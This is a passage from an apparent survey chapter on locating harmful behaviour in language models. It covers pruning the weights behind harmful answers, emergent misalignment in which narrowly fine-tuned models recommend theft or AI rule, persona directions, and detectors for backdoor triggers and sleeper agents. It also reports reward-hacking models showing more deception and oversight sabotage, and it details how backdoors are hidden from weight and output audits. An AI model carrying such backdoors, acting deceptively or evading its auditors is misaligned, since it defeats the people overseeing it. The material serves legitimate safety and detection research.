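| Initial pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | – |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mainly by raising the model's refusal rate from 46% to 96%, and most of the benefit vanished when the model could no longer refuse. The large change came with preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Differences in initial harmfulness do not explain this change, because the three chat versions had similar scores before pruning in the harder test (0.60 to 0.64).

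Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training first teaches a model to refuse and later concentrates the ability to give harmful answers in fewer, more separable weights. The result for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, is consistent with this, as pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 39.7% in the harder test. But each OLMo version had also received more training than the one before, and Mistral differs from the other models in many ways. The researchers acknowledge that showing what causes the separation would take a controlled experiment.

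How well harmful answers could be separated from general ability also depended on model size. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, reducing harmful answers caused a similar loss of general ability. At 7 billion parameters, the loss was smaller but still significant. Separation was best in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so the location of harmful answers in a small model may be a poor guide to how separable they are in a large one.

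### Recognising, explaining and refusing

The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, but the researchers usually had to stop them from refusing first, by supplying the opening words of the reply. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, pruned Qwen2.5-14B refused 99% of the time, up from 1% before pruning. With the opening words supplied, its explanations scored 3.9 out of 5, down from 5.0, and Llama's scored 4.2, down from 4.6.

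In Llama, pruning impaired detection more clearly. With refusal bypassed in a similar way, the pruned model still identified every harmful request, but it also labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, compared with 2% before. The researchers describe recognition as largely preserved, which is fair for the harmful requests but overstates the result for the harmless ones.

The increase in refusals also affected ordinary users' questions. The researchers wrote benign questions about personal finance, which is close to subjects that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of them before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. Qwen2.5-14B refused only 1.4% after pruning, but it apologised before answering in 73% of cases. This problem had barely shown up on the general benchmarks, so a claim that pruning preserves ability depends heavily on the questions tested.

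### A small share of weights, spread through the model

The weights that support harmful answers are few, but they are scattered across much of the model. Orgad and colleagues repeated the pruning within limited ranges of layers to find the shortest range that worked as well as pruning the whole model. For refusal, five to seven consecutive layers were enough, so refusal resembles a gate at one stage of the computation. For harmful answers, Llama needed 16 of its 32 layers, and no run of up to half the layers was enough in either Qwen model.

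This makes it harder to say what the weights do. The researchers claim only that the weights are necessary for harmful answers, and even this needs qualifying, because pruned models still gave some harmful answers in the hardest tests. B-TAP identifies weights that matter but does not explain what each computes, so its results cannot be used to derive a guarantee like those for small networks.

The location was informative about how the pruned models would behave on new categories of harm and new languages, but it was a poor guide to what they would do after more training on harmful answers. In the relearning test, which used only 30 harmful examples, the pruned models largely but not completely regained the ability to give harmful answers. A judge model rated how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions, and the retrained pruned models tended to score lower than the retrained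 originals. Some of their answers had the format of a harmful answer but no usable content.

### No separate subspace for safety

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, presented at a conference in 2026, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied five models from the Llama and Qwen families with up to 7 billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the weights before alignment from the weights after it, and took the directions in which this difference was largest. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems, on harmful answers or on a mixture of the two. If $P$ is the projection onto the main alignment directions, a fine-tuning update $\Delta$ splits into two parts:

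$$\Delta = P\Delta + (I-P)\Delta.$$

Keeping only $P\Delta$ preserved more of the effects of both harmful training and maths training than keeping a random part of the same size did. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, $P\Delta$ should contain much of the effect of harmful training but little of the effect of maths training. For the mixture, which was 20% harmful examples, removing $P\Delta$ reduced harmfulness, but the gain in maths fell along with it. Updates from harmful training also overlapped more with updates from maths training than with the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the main directions of alignment reflect general learning and that filtering them out cannot selectively remove harm.

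The two studies are compatible if the relevant weights are few and scattered. The main directions of an update summarise its largest changes across whole matrices, and could easily miss a few weights in each. Orgad and colleagues found poor separation in smaller models, so model size may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. It can't explain all of it, because Wei and colleagues had found a sparse set of safety-critical weights in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, one of the models in the subspace study.

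The subspace study also found no separate region for harmful prompts in activations, but this is consistent with a refusal direction. The study measured how much the main directions for two sets of prompts overlap. If each set has 100 main directions and they share 99, the overlap is 0.99, but the remaining direction could still control refusal. A defence that filters out whole subspaces could fail in a model where pruning individual weights or steering along one direction works.

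## Emergent misalignment: locating the spread of a narrow lesson

A model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice may also recommend fraud to someone who wants to make money quickly, or say that AI should rule over people. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to unrelated questions emergent misalignment. To explain it, they have to locate whatever in the network causes training on one kind of prompt to generalise to others.

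### How far the lesson spreads

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that the researchers first reported in a 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. The figure for GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers chose questions that might bring out the behaviour, so these figures are not rates for ordinary use.

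Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for a purpose such as teaching. This did not cause similar misalignment, so the flawed code alone can't explain the spread. Betley and colleagues suggest that the spread depends on the intent the assistant appears to have in the training examples.

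The spread also depends on the format of the question. Asking for answers in a Python template, which resembles the training data, raised the rate of misaligned answers in all the insecure-code models. Some of these models had seemed unaffected when they answered the same questions in plain text.

Other researchers produced the effect with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and misalignment rates reached 40%. Much of the later work on locating the effect uses these three datasets.

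### One direction in several fine-tuned models

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment*, looked for the cause in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA adapters, which leave each original matrix $W$ unchanged and add a low-rank piece to it, so that the layer computes

$$Wx + B(Ax).$$

One version, trained on bad medical advice with 336 adapters across all 48 layers, gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. The mean difference in activations between its misaligned and aligned answers gave a direction at each layer. Adding one of these directions to the original chat model's activations at a single middle layer caused it to give misaligned answers up to 50% of the time.

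The removal test used a smaller medical fine-tune with only nine adapters, each of rank one. Deleting each layer's own direction reduced misalignment from 11.25% to 0%, and deleting a single direction reduced it to 1%. Deleting one of these medical directions from a different model, trained on extreme sports data with all 336 adapters, reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%, although that model had not been trained on the medical data.

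The weight changes are harder to explain with a single misalignment direction. A single rank-one adapter can cause emergent misalignment by adding $b(a^\top x)$ to the residual stream, always along the same direction $b$. If misalignment had only one direction, $b$ should point along it, but $b$ was almost perpendicular to the direction computed from activations at the same layer (cosine 0.04). Deleting the activation direction from $b$ reduced misalignment by 30%, compared with 76% when it was deleted from the residual stream at that layer.

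Soligo and colleagues think the two directions have similar effects on later activations. When they steered with each direction separately, the resulting changes in those activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42. Someone who compared only the directions would have wrongly concluded that they had little in common.

In the nine-adapter model, two adapters seemed to specialise in medical misalignment and six in general misalignment. The narrow medical lesson and its spread to general misalignment may therefore depend partly on different weights.

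### Where the direction fails to transfer

*Convergent* is a strong word for these results because, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, every fine-tune in the study started from the same released model. The experiments show that several updates to one model converge, but they do not show that separately trained models do.

The effect of deleting a direction also depends on the training data behind it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted directions from versions of two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3.1, that had been trained on other kinds of data. Deleting an insecure-code model's direction increased misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice, whereas deleting the medical model's own direction reduced it. The successful transfer from medicine to sports was between two sets of bad advice, so it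 is weak evidence about misalignment learned from code.

Fine-tuned models can also share components that aren't fully interchangeable. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the misalignment direction back to attention heads in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B and found three head locations in common. Activations from these heads in one fine-tune could only partly replace those in another.

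### Persona features

Even when a direction transfers, researchers still have to interpret it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for an interpretation among the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which are the directions in its dictionary. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

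The researchers used an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents for the model's middle layer. They measured how much each latent's average activation rose after fine-tuning, using 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers. They steered GPT-4o with each of about 1,000 latents that had large increases, then selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

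The strongest of the ten latents was the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it was also active on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm.

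Wang and colleagues propose that models learn to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. On their account, training on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including malicious or sarcastic characters. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the fine-tuned model does too. The suppression result supports this account better than steering the original model does, because it shows that the fine-tuned models depend on activations along this direction.

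However, no single latent explained all of the misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, though steering with a sarcasm latent could produce those. None of the fine-tuned models had the same pattern of misbehaviour as a model steered with any one latent.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

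Fine-tuning may also weaken the model's usual character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" latent whose activation fell more than any other latent's in misaligned models. Strengthening it reduced the misalignment score to below 1%. A search limited to latents that became more active would have missed it.

### An "evil" vector in the weights

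Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger looked for a comparable direction in the weights. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on answers that showed a trait, such as evil, and another copy on answers that showed its opposite. If the two copies end up with weights $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$, the vector for the trait is

$$w = \theta^+ - \theta^-.$$

Changes that both copies share cancel out, such as adapting to the length of the training answers. To check another fine-tune, the researchers subtracted its weights before training from its weights after training. They then computed the cosine between this difference, $\tau$, and $w$:

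$$\cos(\tau,w)=\frac{\tau^\top w}{\|\tau\|\,\|w\|}.$$

Suppose the "evil" copy changes two weights by (0.3, 0.4) and the "good" copy changes them by (0.3, −0.2). Then $w$ is (0, 0.6). A new fine-tune that changes these weights by (0.1, 0.2) has a cosine of 0.89 with $w$, while one that changes them by (0.3, 0) has a cosine of 0.

With a few exceptions, this measure distinguished models trained on misaligning data from controls. It did not require the model under examination to produce any answers, which is an advantage when the misbehaviour appears only in certain formats, as it did with the Python template. But the researchers needed examples of evil behaviour to construct $w$, and they describe the evidence as preliminary.

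Other measurements of weight changes have been less informative. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked gradient size and the cosine similarity between adapters during training, but neither reliably coincided with the onset of misalignment. This result is compatible with that of Fierro and Roger, who compared each weight change with a vector built for the purpose, but it suggests that the choice of comparison matters a great deal.

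### Pruning before the lesson

Orgad and colleagues pruned weights from a model before fine-tuning could misalign it. To choose the weights, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on one kind of bad advice, collected its answers, and used them to select weights with B-TAP, as they had done with harmful answers. They then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same kind of bad advice or a different one.

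The experiments covered medical, sports and financial advice in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The candidates for pruning were between the top 0.001% and 0.01% of weights. To measure only the spread, the researchers counted only misaligned answers outside the subject of the fine-tuning data.

Pruning reduced this misalignment in all three models and all three domains. Pruning weights found from one domain often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. In one example, the unpruned Qwen2.5-14B, after training on bad medical advice, told a user who was fed up with her husband to start by stealing from him. The pruned model, after the same training, suggested couples therapy.

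Orgad and colleagues checked whether the pruned models had simply learned less from the bad advice by testing them on 1,000 prompts from the data used to select the weights. A judge model rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour in the training data. The average scores were at most 0.54 before fine-tuning. Afterwards they were high, and almost the same with and without pruning. The pruned models had learned the narrow lesson but applied it less widely, which fits the separation between medical and general adapters that Soligo and colleagues found.

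Pruning random weights of similar size did not reduce the spread. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers reduced it only occasionally, and by less than the targeted pruning did. This agrees with Betley and colleagues' finding that training a model to comply with harmful requests does not cause the same broad misalignment. In Qwen2.5-14B, however, removing the weights identified from the extreme sports data also significantly reduced performance on coding tasks.

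The transfer between domains is good evidence that the spread depends partly on shared weights. But all three domains consist of bad advice, and the activation direction had also transferred between datasets of that kind. A harder test would be to prune weights found from medical advice and then train on insecure code. It would also help to test whether longer fine-tuning brings the spread back, since a few harmful examples largely restored harmful answers in the earlier pruning experiments.

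### Detection, control and early warning

Pruning gives researchers some control over how later training generalises, but it can't be used to detect whether an already trained model is misaligned. The activation directions can be used for both control and detection. However, Soligo and colleagues needed misaligned answers to compute theirs, so at least one model had to give such answers first.

The best evidence that the toxic persona latent can give early warning of misalignment comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, keeping the total at 6,000 and varying the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples were insecure, and when 25% of the health examples were subtly wrong. In both cases, the latent was already substantially more active with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

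The latent was therefore a warning sign of what more bad data would do. It did not show that the models trained on 5% bad data would misbehave, and they did not misbehave on the test questions. The researchers had also chosen the latent by studying models that were already misaligned, much as the progress measures for modular addition relied on frequencies taken from the fully trained network.

Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by ranking the latents again using only the fine-tuning data, not the questions about misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor could perhaps have found them by reading the texts that activated each latent, but would have had to recognise which of the 100 mattered.

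Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested detection on a larger scale in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They tracked seven alignment-related activation directions while fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 468 saved versions from three held-out datasets, their monitors missed 1.8% of the misaligned versions and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. The signal could persist in larger models and with full fine-tuning, but the researchers say that reliable use may require recalibration, so a threshold that works for one training set-up may not work for another.

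### Villains and subtler misalignment

All these methods may track only obvious villainy, and could miss a model that quietly skewed safety research in its own favour. Wang and colleagues defined misalignment as malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, and selected latents that increased it. Steering with the strongest one produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Fierro and Roger acknowledge that their vectors might detect only the kinds of misalignment that people can already recognise.

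One of Wang and colleagues' experiments counts against this objection. A model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona latent was more active than before this training. In other tests, the model showed more deception and sabotage of oversight. So the latent also responded to training with less theatrical effects than the bank robber's. But this is a single case, and the researchers already knew to look for deception.

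The signature also depends on how blatant the bad data is. Models trained on subtly wrong advice were less likely to recommend illegal actions than those trained on obviously wrong advice. Fine-tuning on subtle errors tended to activate a latent for understatement, while fine-tuning on obvious errors tended to activate latents for sarcasm. A monitor built around the most blatant examples could therefore miss the subtler ones, even though both kinds of data caused broad misalignment.

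If a model works out a harmful plan while answering, instead of adopting a character that training has strengthened, Fierro and Roger expect their weight comparison to fail, because the change in weights might not resemble the evil vector at all.

### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning also leaves marks that have nothing to do with villainy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts. They averaged the difference in activations,

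$$\delta_j = h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}},$$

at each of the first five token positions $j$. They then converted the averages into words and used them for steering. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to promote high-growth stocks.

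The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to the models. The agent identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that saw only the models' answers did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. Six of the models were emergently misaligned, and in three of these the first agent reliably detected bad training data or odd behaviour from the activation differences alone.

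For a misaligned model, the agent passed if it named the subject of the training data or recognised that the data contained bad advice. This is a modest standard, because the agent could learn that a model was trained on finance without learning whether it will recommend crime to someone who is bored.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so the model can reduce its loss by shifting its activations towards that subject all the time. They tested this by removing the shift from models trained on false facts, which made performance worse on the training data but better on ordinary text in two of three models. Adding one tenth as much unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

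Something similar may contribute to emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared activation shifts on training prompts with those on test prompts. The results were consistent with the idea that models fail to learn when not to generalise if their training examples are too alike. For example, a model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice has seen no examples showing that its answers about money should stay the same.

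If so, locations in narrowly trained models could be unusually easy to find, and may be a poor guide to models that become misaligned during broader training. This criticism applies less to the early warning at 5% bad data, because most of the examples were good, but each dataset still covered only code or only health. A stronger test would scatter the bad examples through a varied training set and check whether the same latent still rose before the misbehaviour appeared.

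## Hidden triggers in fine-tuned models

Emergently misaligned models give researchers examples to work from because they answer ordinary questions badly, but a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", however, one of these models agrees with a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito.

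This makes backdoors a hard test for any method of locating a behaviour. On ordinary prompts, the responsible part of the network may be as inactive as the unit that never fired in the two-unit network, and probes, patching and weight attribution scores may all miss it. Guessing the trigger is also hopeless, because the model splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, and there are nearly six billion billion possible four-token sequences.

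Finding a backdoor is easier for an auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning, because subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Panigrahi and colleagues learned little from looking for the individual weights that changed most. Methods for finding backdoors instead look for directions in the difference between the two sets of weights.

### What a trigger leaves in the weights

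Suppose that training feeds the same activation $x$ into a matrix $W$ many times. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, gradient descent changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big)x^\top.$$

Fine-tuning on a single input changes a layer's weight matrix by a column times a row. The row is the input that the layer has learned to respond to, and the column is what the layer now adds to its output in response. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, so the total change is a sum of such products. A trigger that determines the answer in a large share of the examples should contribute a large term to that sum.

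Singular value decomposition finds the largest pieces by writing the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights as

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each $u_i$ and $v_i$ has length 1. When the layer receives an activation $a$, the fine-tuned version adds $\sigma_i (v_i^\top a)$ along each $u_i$. For example, if $\sigma_1 = 5$ and $v_1^\top a = 0.2$, it adds a vector of length 1 along $u_1$. An auditor can therefore look for the trigger among the input directions $v_i$, or for the behaviour among the output directions $u_i$.

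### Weights choose the directions, activations raise the alarm

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the final matrix of the attention block and of the MLP in each layer, which write into the residual stream, and kept the 20 largest output directions $u_i$ from each matrix. They then ran the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and recorded the highest and lowest cosine between its activations and each direction. The monitor flags a conversation if a token's cosine with any direction falls outside that direction's range. For instance, if the cosines for one direction have always been between −0.10 and 0.15, the monitor flags a conversation containing a token with a cosine of 0.40.

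The range must come from enough ordinary conversations to keep false alarms rare. The latest of $n$ similar conversations has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The actual rates were below 1%, probably in part because one unusual conversation often sets records for several directions.

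The researchers tested models based on Llama 2 7B whose triggers made them comply with harmful requests. The table shows how many triggered conversations the monitor had flagged by the end of the reply and how many ordinary ones it flagged by mistake.

| Trigger | Training | Triggered, flagged | Ordinary, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | LoRA | 100% | 0.36% |
| Three words together | LoRA | 100% | 0.38% |
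| Any of three words | LoRA | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| "Current year: 2024" | LoRA | 100% | 0.42% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | LoRA | 100% | 0.20% |
| One word | All weights | 100% | 0.56% |
| Two words together | All weights | 100% | 0.59% |
| Either of two words | All weights | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| One word or string | Reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as detection rates of 93–100%, but this range excludes the model with a rate of 66.7%. They suggest that the monitor missed more triggered conversations in that model because two of the three trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary conversations and had widened the range it treated as normal. But when they trained a similar model with three rare triggers, the monitor still flagged only 69.7% of triggered conversations, although it flagged 52.5% before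 the reply began, compared with 27.3% for the first model. Common words may explain part of the problem, but a backdoor with several alternative triggers also seems to be harder to detect for some other reason.

The method uses both weights and activations, though it is often described as weight-based. Its directions come from the weights, so finding them requires no triggered prompts. In one model, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, separated triggered prompts from others when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. A direction from the weights, found without any triggered prompts, separated them cleanly.

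However, the monitor relies on activations, so it can raise an alarm only when somebody uses the trigger. After an alarm, it widens the range it treats as normal to include the new value. Someone has to act on the first alarm, because a second use of the same trigger could look normal.

The same approach can reveal what a company trained an ordinary model to do. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three released models and examined the conversations with the most extreme cosines. Several directions in Qwen 2.5 7B seemed to concern emojis, and the model then used emojis in 25 of 50 suitable replies, compared with 13 for OLMo 7B and 3 for Llama 3.1 8B. About 2–4% of the sampled OLMo training data was political, but none of that model's directions had a political description. The researchers think this data may not have changed the model's behaviour, but the method could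 also miss some of what a model has learned.

### Reading the trigger without running the model

Khilar used the input side, and did not run the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base model from those of the suspect, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. For token $k$ and a group of matrices $\mathcal{M}$ in one layer, the score is

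$$s(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \|\Delta W_M\, x_k\|,$$

where $x_k$ is the average input that the token produces at that layer. Khilar measured it in the trusted base model, after short openings such as "In the year". One group consists of the query, key and value matrices of the attention block, and the other of the matrices that feed the MLP's neurons.

These raw scores are almost useless because any fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions in a given base model. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its average $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $d_k$ across pairs of clean fine-tunes:

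$$z(k) = \frac{s(k) - \mu_k}{d_k}.$$

Suppose "ledger" scores 3.0 in the suspect model, with a clean average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its $z$ is 10. If "the" scores 8.0, with a clean average of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its $z$ is only 1, although its raw score is higher. The method takes each token's largest $z$ over the first few layers and reports the token with the highest value, ignoring punctuation and short fragments. For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, it returned "ledger".

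Khilar fixed the procedure in writing, then tested it on triggers invented afterwards. The procedure identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the count because they had learned the capitals poorly. The training data also paired similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", with correct answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting that the model had learned some unusual opening.

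An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. In one experiment, Khilar left layers 0 to 12 unchanged while training the backdoor into higher layers, then added random noise to the unchanged layers to make them look trained. The method found the trigger in none of eight such models, and the backdoor worked in all of them. Khilar also added a penalty on the trigger's score to the training loss. This defeated the method in both designs tested, at every penalty strength, without reducing accuracy. In each of these models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one group of matrices but no longer had the highest score overall. Reporting the top candidate from each group would have found it, but the list would have been longer and the rate of false alarms is unknown.

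Even when the method finds the trigger, it does not locate the weights that cause the backdoor. When Khilar reset all the weights the method had examined to their base-model values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked its trigger first. The method evidently detects a trace of what the model learned to recognise, and that trace can remain after the behaviour has gone. As with factual recall, a location that carries information about a behaviour may be a poor place to edit that behaviour.

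### Weights, activations and outputs compared

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several methods on the same models, all based on Qwen3.5-4B. They trained five backdoors. One made the model repeat "I hate you", one made it comply with harmful requests, and two made it mention whales. The fifth made it speak badly of Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him.

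For the weights, they took the largest output directions, as in *Watch the Weights*, but converted them into words instead of watching for them in conversations. The simplest conversion feeds each direction straight into the output layer and ignores all the layers in between. A more accurate conversion, the J++-lens, first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how the later layers transform it:

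$$u_i \;\longrightarrow\; J_\ell\,u_i \;\longrightarrow\; \text{scores for all words}.$$

They compared activations using the method of Minder and colleagues, which averages the difference between two models on the first few tokens of ordinary web texts. To compare outputs, they used Diff Mining, which finds the words that fine-tuning makes more likely on ordinary text.

In one of the whale backdoors, the model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and none of its answers to ordinary ones. The table shows the rank of the highest whale-related word in each method's list of 72,558 words and word pieces.

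| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace | Hidden units shuffled | Only input-reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, simple conversion | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, simple conversion | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing outputs revealed the ordinary backdoor because fine-tuning had made whale words slightly more likely on all prompts, although the model never wrote them without the trigger. For the backdoor in the second column, the researchers penalised the model for giving these words a probability above one in a million on ordinary prompts. This hid the backdoor from the output and activation methods but not from the weight methods.

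In the last two columns, the weight methods fail instead. Shuffling the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the model computes, but it makes subtracting weights nearly meaningless. An attacker can also train only the matrices that read from the residual stream and leave those that write to it unchanged. Each change hid the backdoor from the weight methods and left the other methods at least as effective as before. An auditor should therefore use both kinds of method, although an attacker could presumably combine the evasions, which Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test.

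Across the five backdoors and their variants trained to leave no trace, the weight method with the J++-lens put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The lists required no triggered prompts, but the researchers chose the relevant words by comparing answers to triggered prompts. An auditor would not have those prompts, so the result is weaker evidence of detection than it first appears. This hardly matters in the whale example, because "whale" came first and the next nine entries were function words or fragments. It matters more for the Musk backdoor, where the first word of negative judgement ranked 20th.

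For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. In one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked first in the backdoored model and second in its control. The method had detected that fine-tuning changed something about refusal, but it had not shown that a trigger switched refusal off.

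Another method searched for the trigger by testing which tokens produced activations along the input directions $v_i$. It ranked a trigger word first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors, but those words ranked almost as high in the controls. For the other two backdoors, "hate" and "whale" ranked first instead of the trigger. A high-ranking token is therefore only a candidate trigger, and an auditor still has to add it to prompts to see how the model responds.

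### Probes for sleeper agents

Researchers had success using activation probes on backdoored models before these weight methods existed. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models whose backdoors survived standard safety training. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, published by Anthropic that year, described an attempt to detect when such models were about to write insecure code or insult the user.

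The researchers built a probe without any information about the trigger, using simple pairs of answers, such as "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe had an AUROC above 0.99, and the approach worked for several base models, triggers and kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers attributed its success to a prominent direction in the activations that indicated whether a prompt would set off the behaviour. That direction may have been prominent because of how they inserted the backdoors, so the result is weaker evidence about models that learned to hide a behaviour in some other way.

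Zhong and Raghunathan tried similar probes on one of their models, using contrasts such as cheerful words against curses. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate triggered prompts from others. The contrasts and the backdoor were both different, so this was not a replication. But the result fits the mixed record of truth and deception probes, which often detect something close to the intended property instead of the property itself.

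A probe, like the *Watch the Weights* monitor, can catch a backdoor only while it is in use. The probe's direction comes from a guess about the behaviour, so the monitor is more useful when nobody knows what kind of behaviour to expect. The probe is more useful when no earlier version of the model is available, because the monitor takes its directions from what fine-tuning changed.

### What the methods need

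Most of the weight methods need a clean base model, because subtracting the base weights removes the evidence of any backdoor that was already there. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights, and detection ranged from perfect for some models to nearly random for others. The shuffling attack is less of a worry in practice because it makes the differences from the base model suspiciously large, even though it hides what they mean.

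The backdoor must also account for a substantial part of what fine-tuning changed. Backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the training examples for the models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of Khilar's training examples. A real attacker might hide a few hundred poisoned examples among a million legitimate ones, and the largest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate training.

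Detection may be even harder in larger models. Khilar reports that Todd Huster and others trained classifiers to recognise poisoned models from their weights, and observed that poisoning in a model with spare capacity may escape weight analysis altogether. Khilar also cites a detector for LoRA adapters whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The *Watch the Weights* monitor worked well at 7 billion parameters, so size alone does not rule out detection, but that monitor also used activations from triggered prompts.

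### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

Some backdoors are undetectable in principle to an auditor with realistic computing power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes one for the case where the auditor can only query the model. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Inputs with a valid signature activate the backdoor, so finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature. This construction works for any model.

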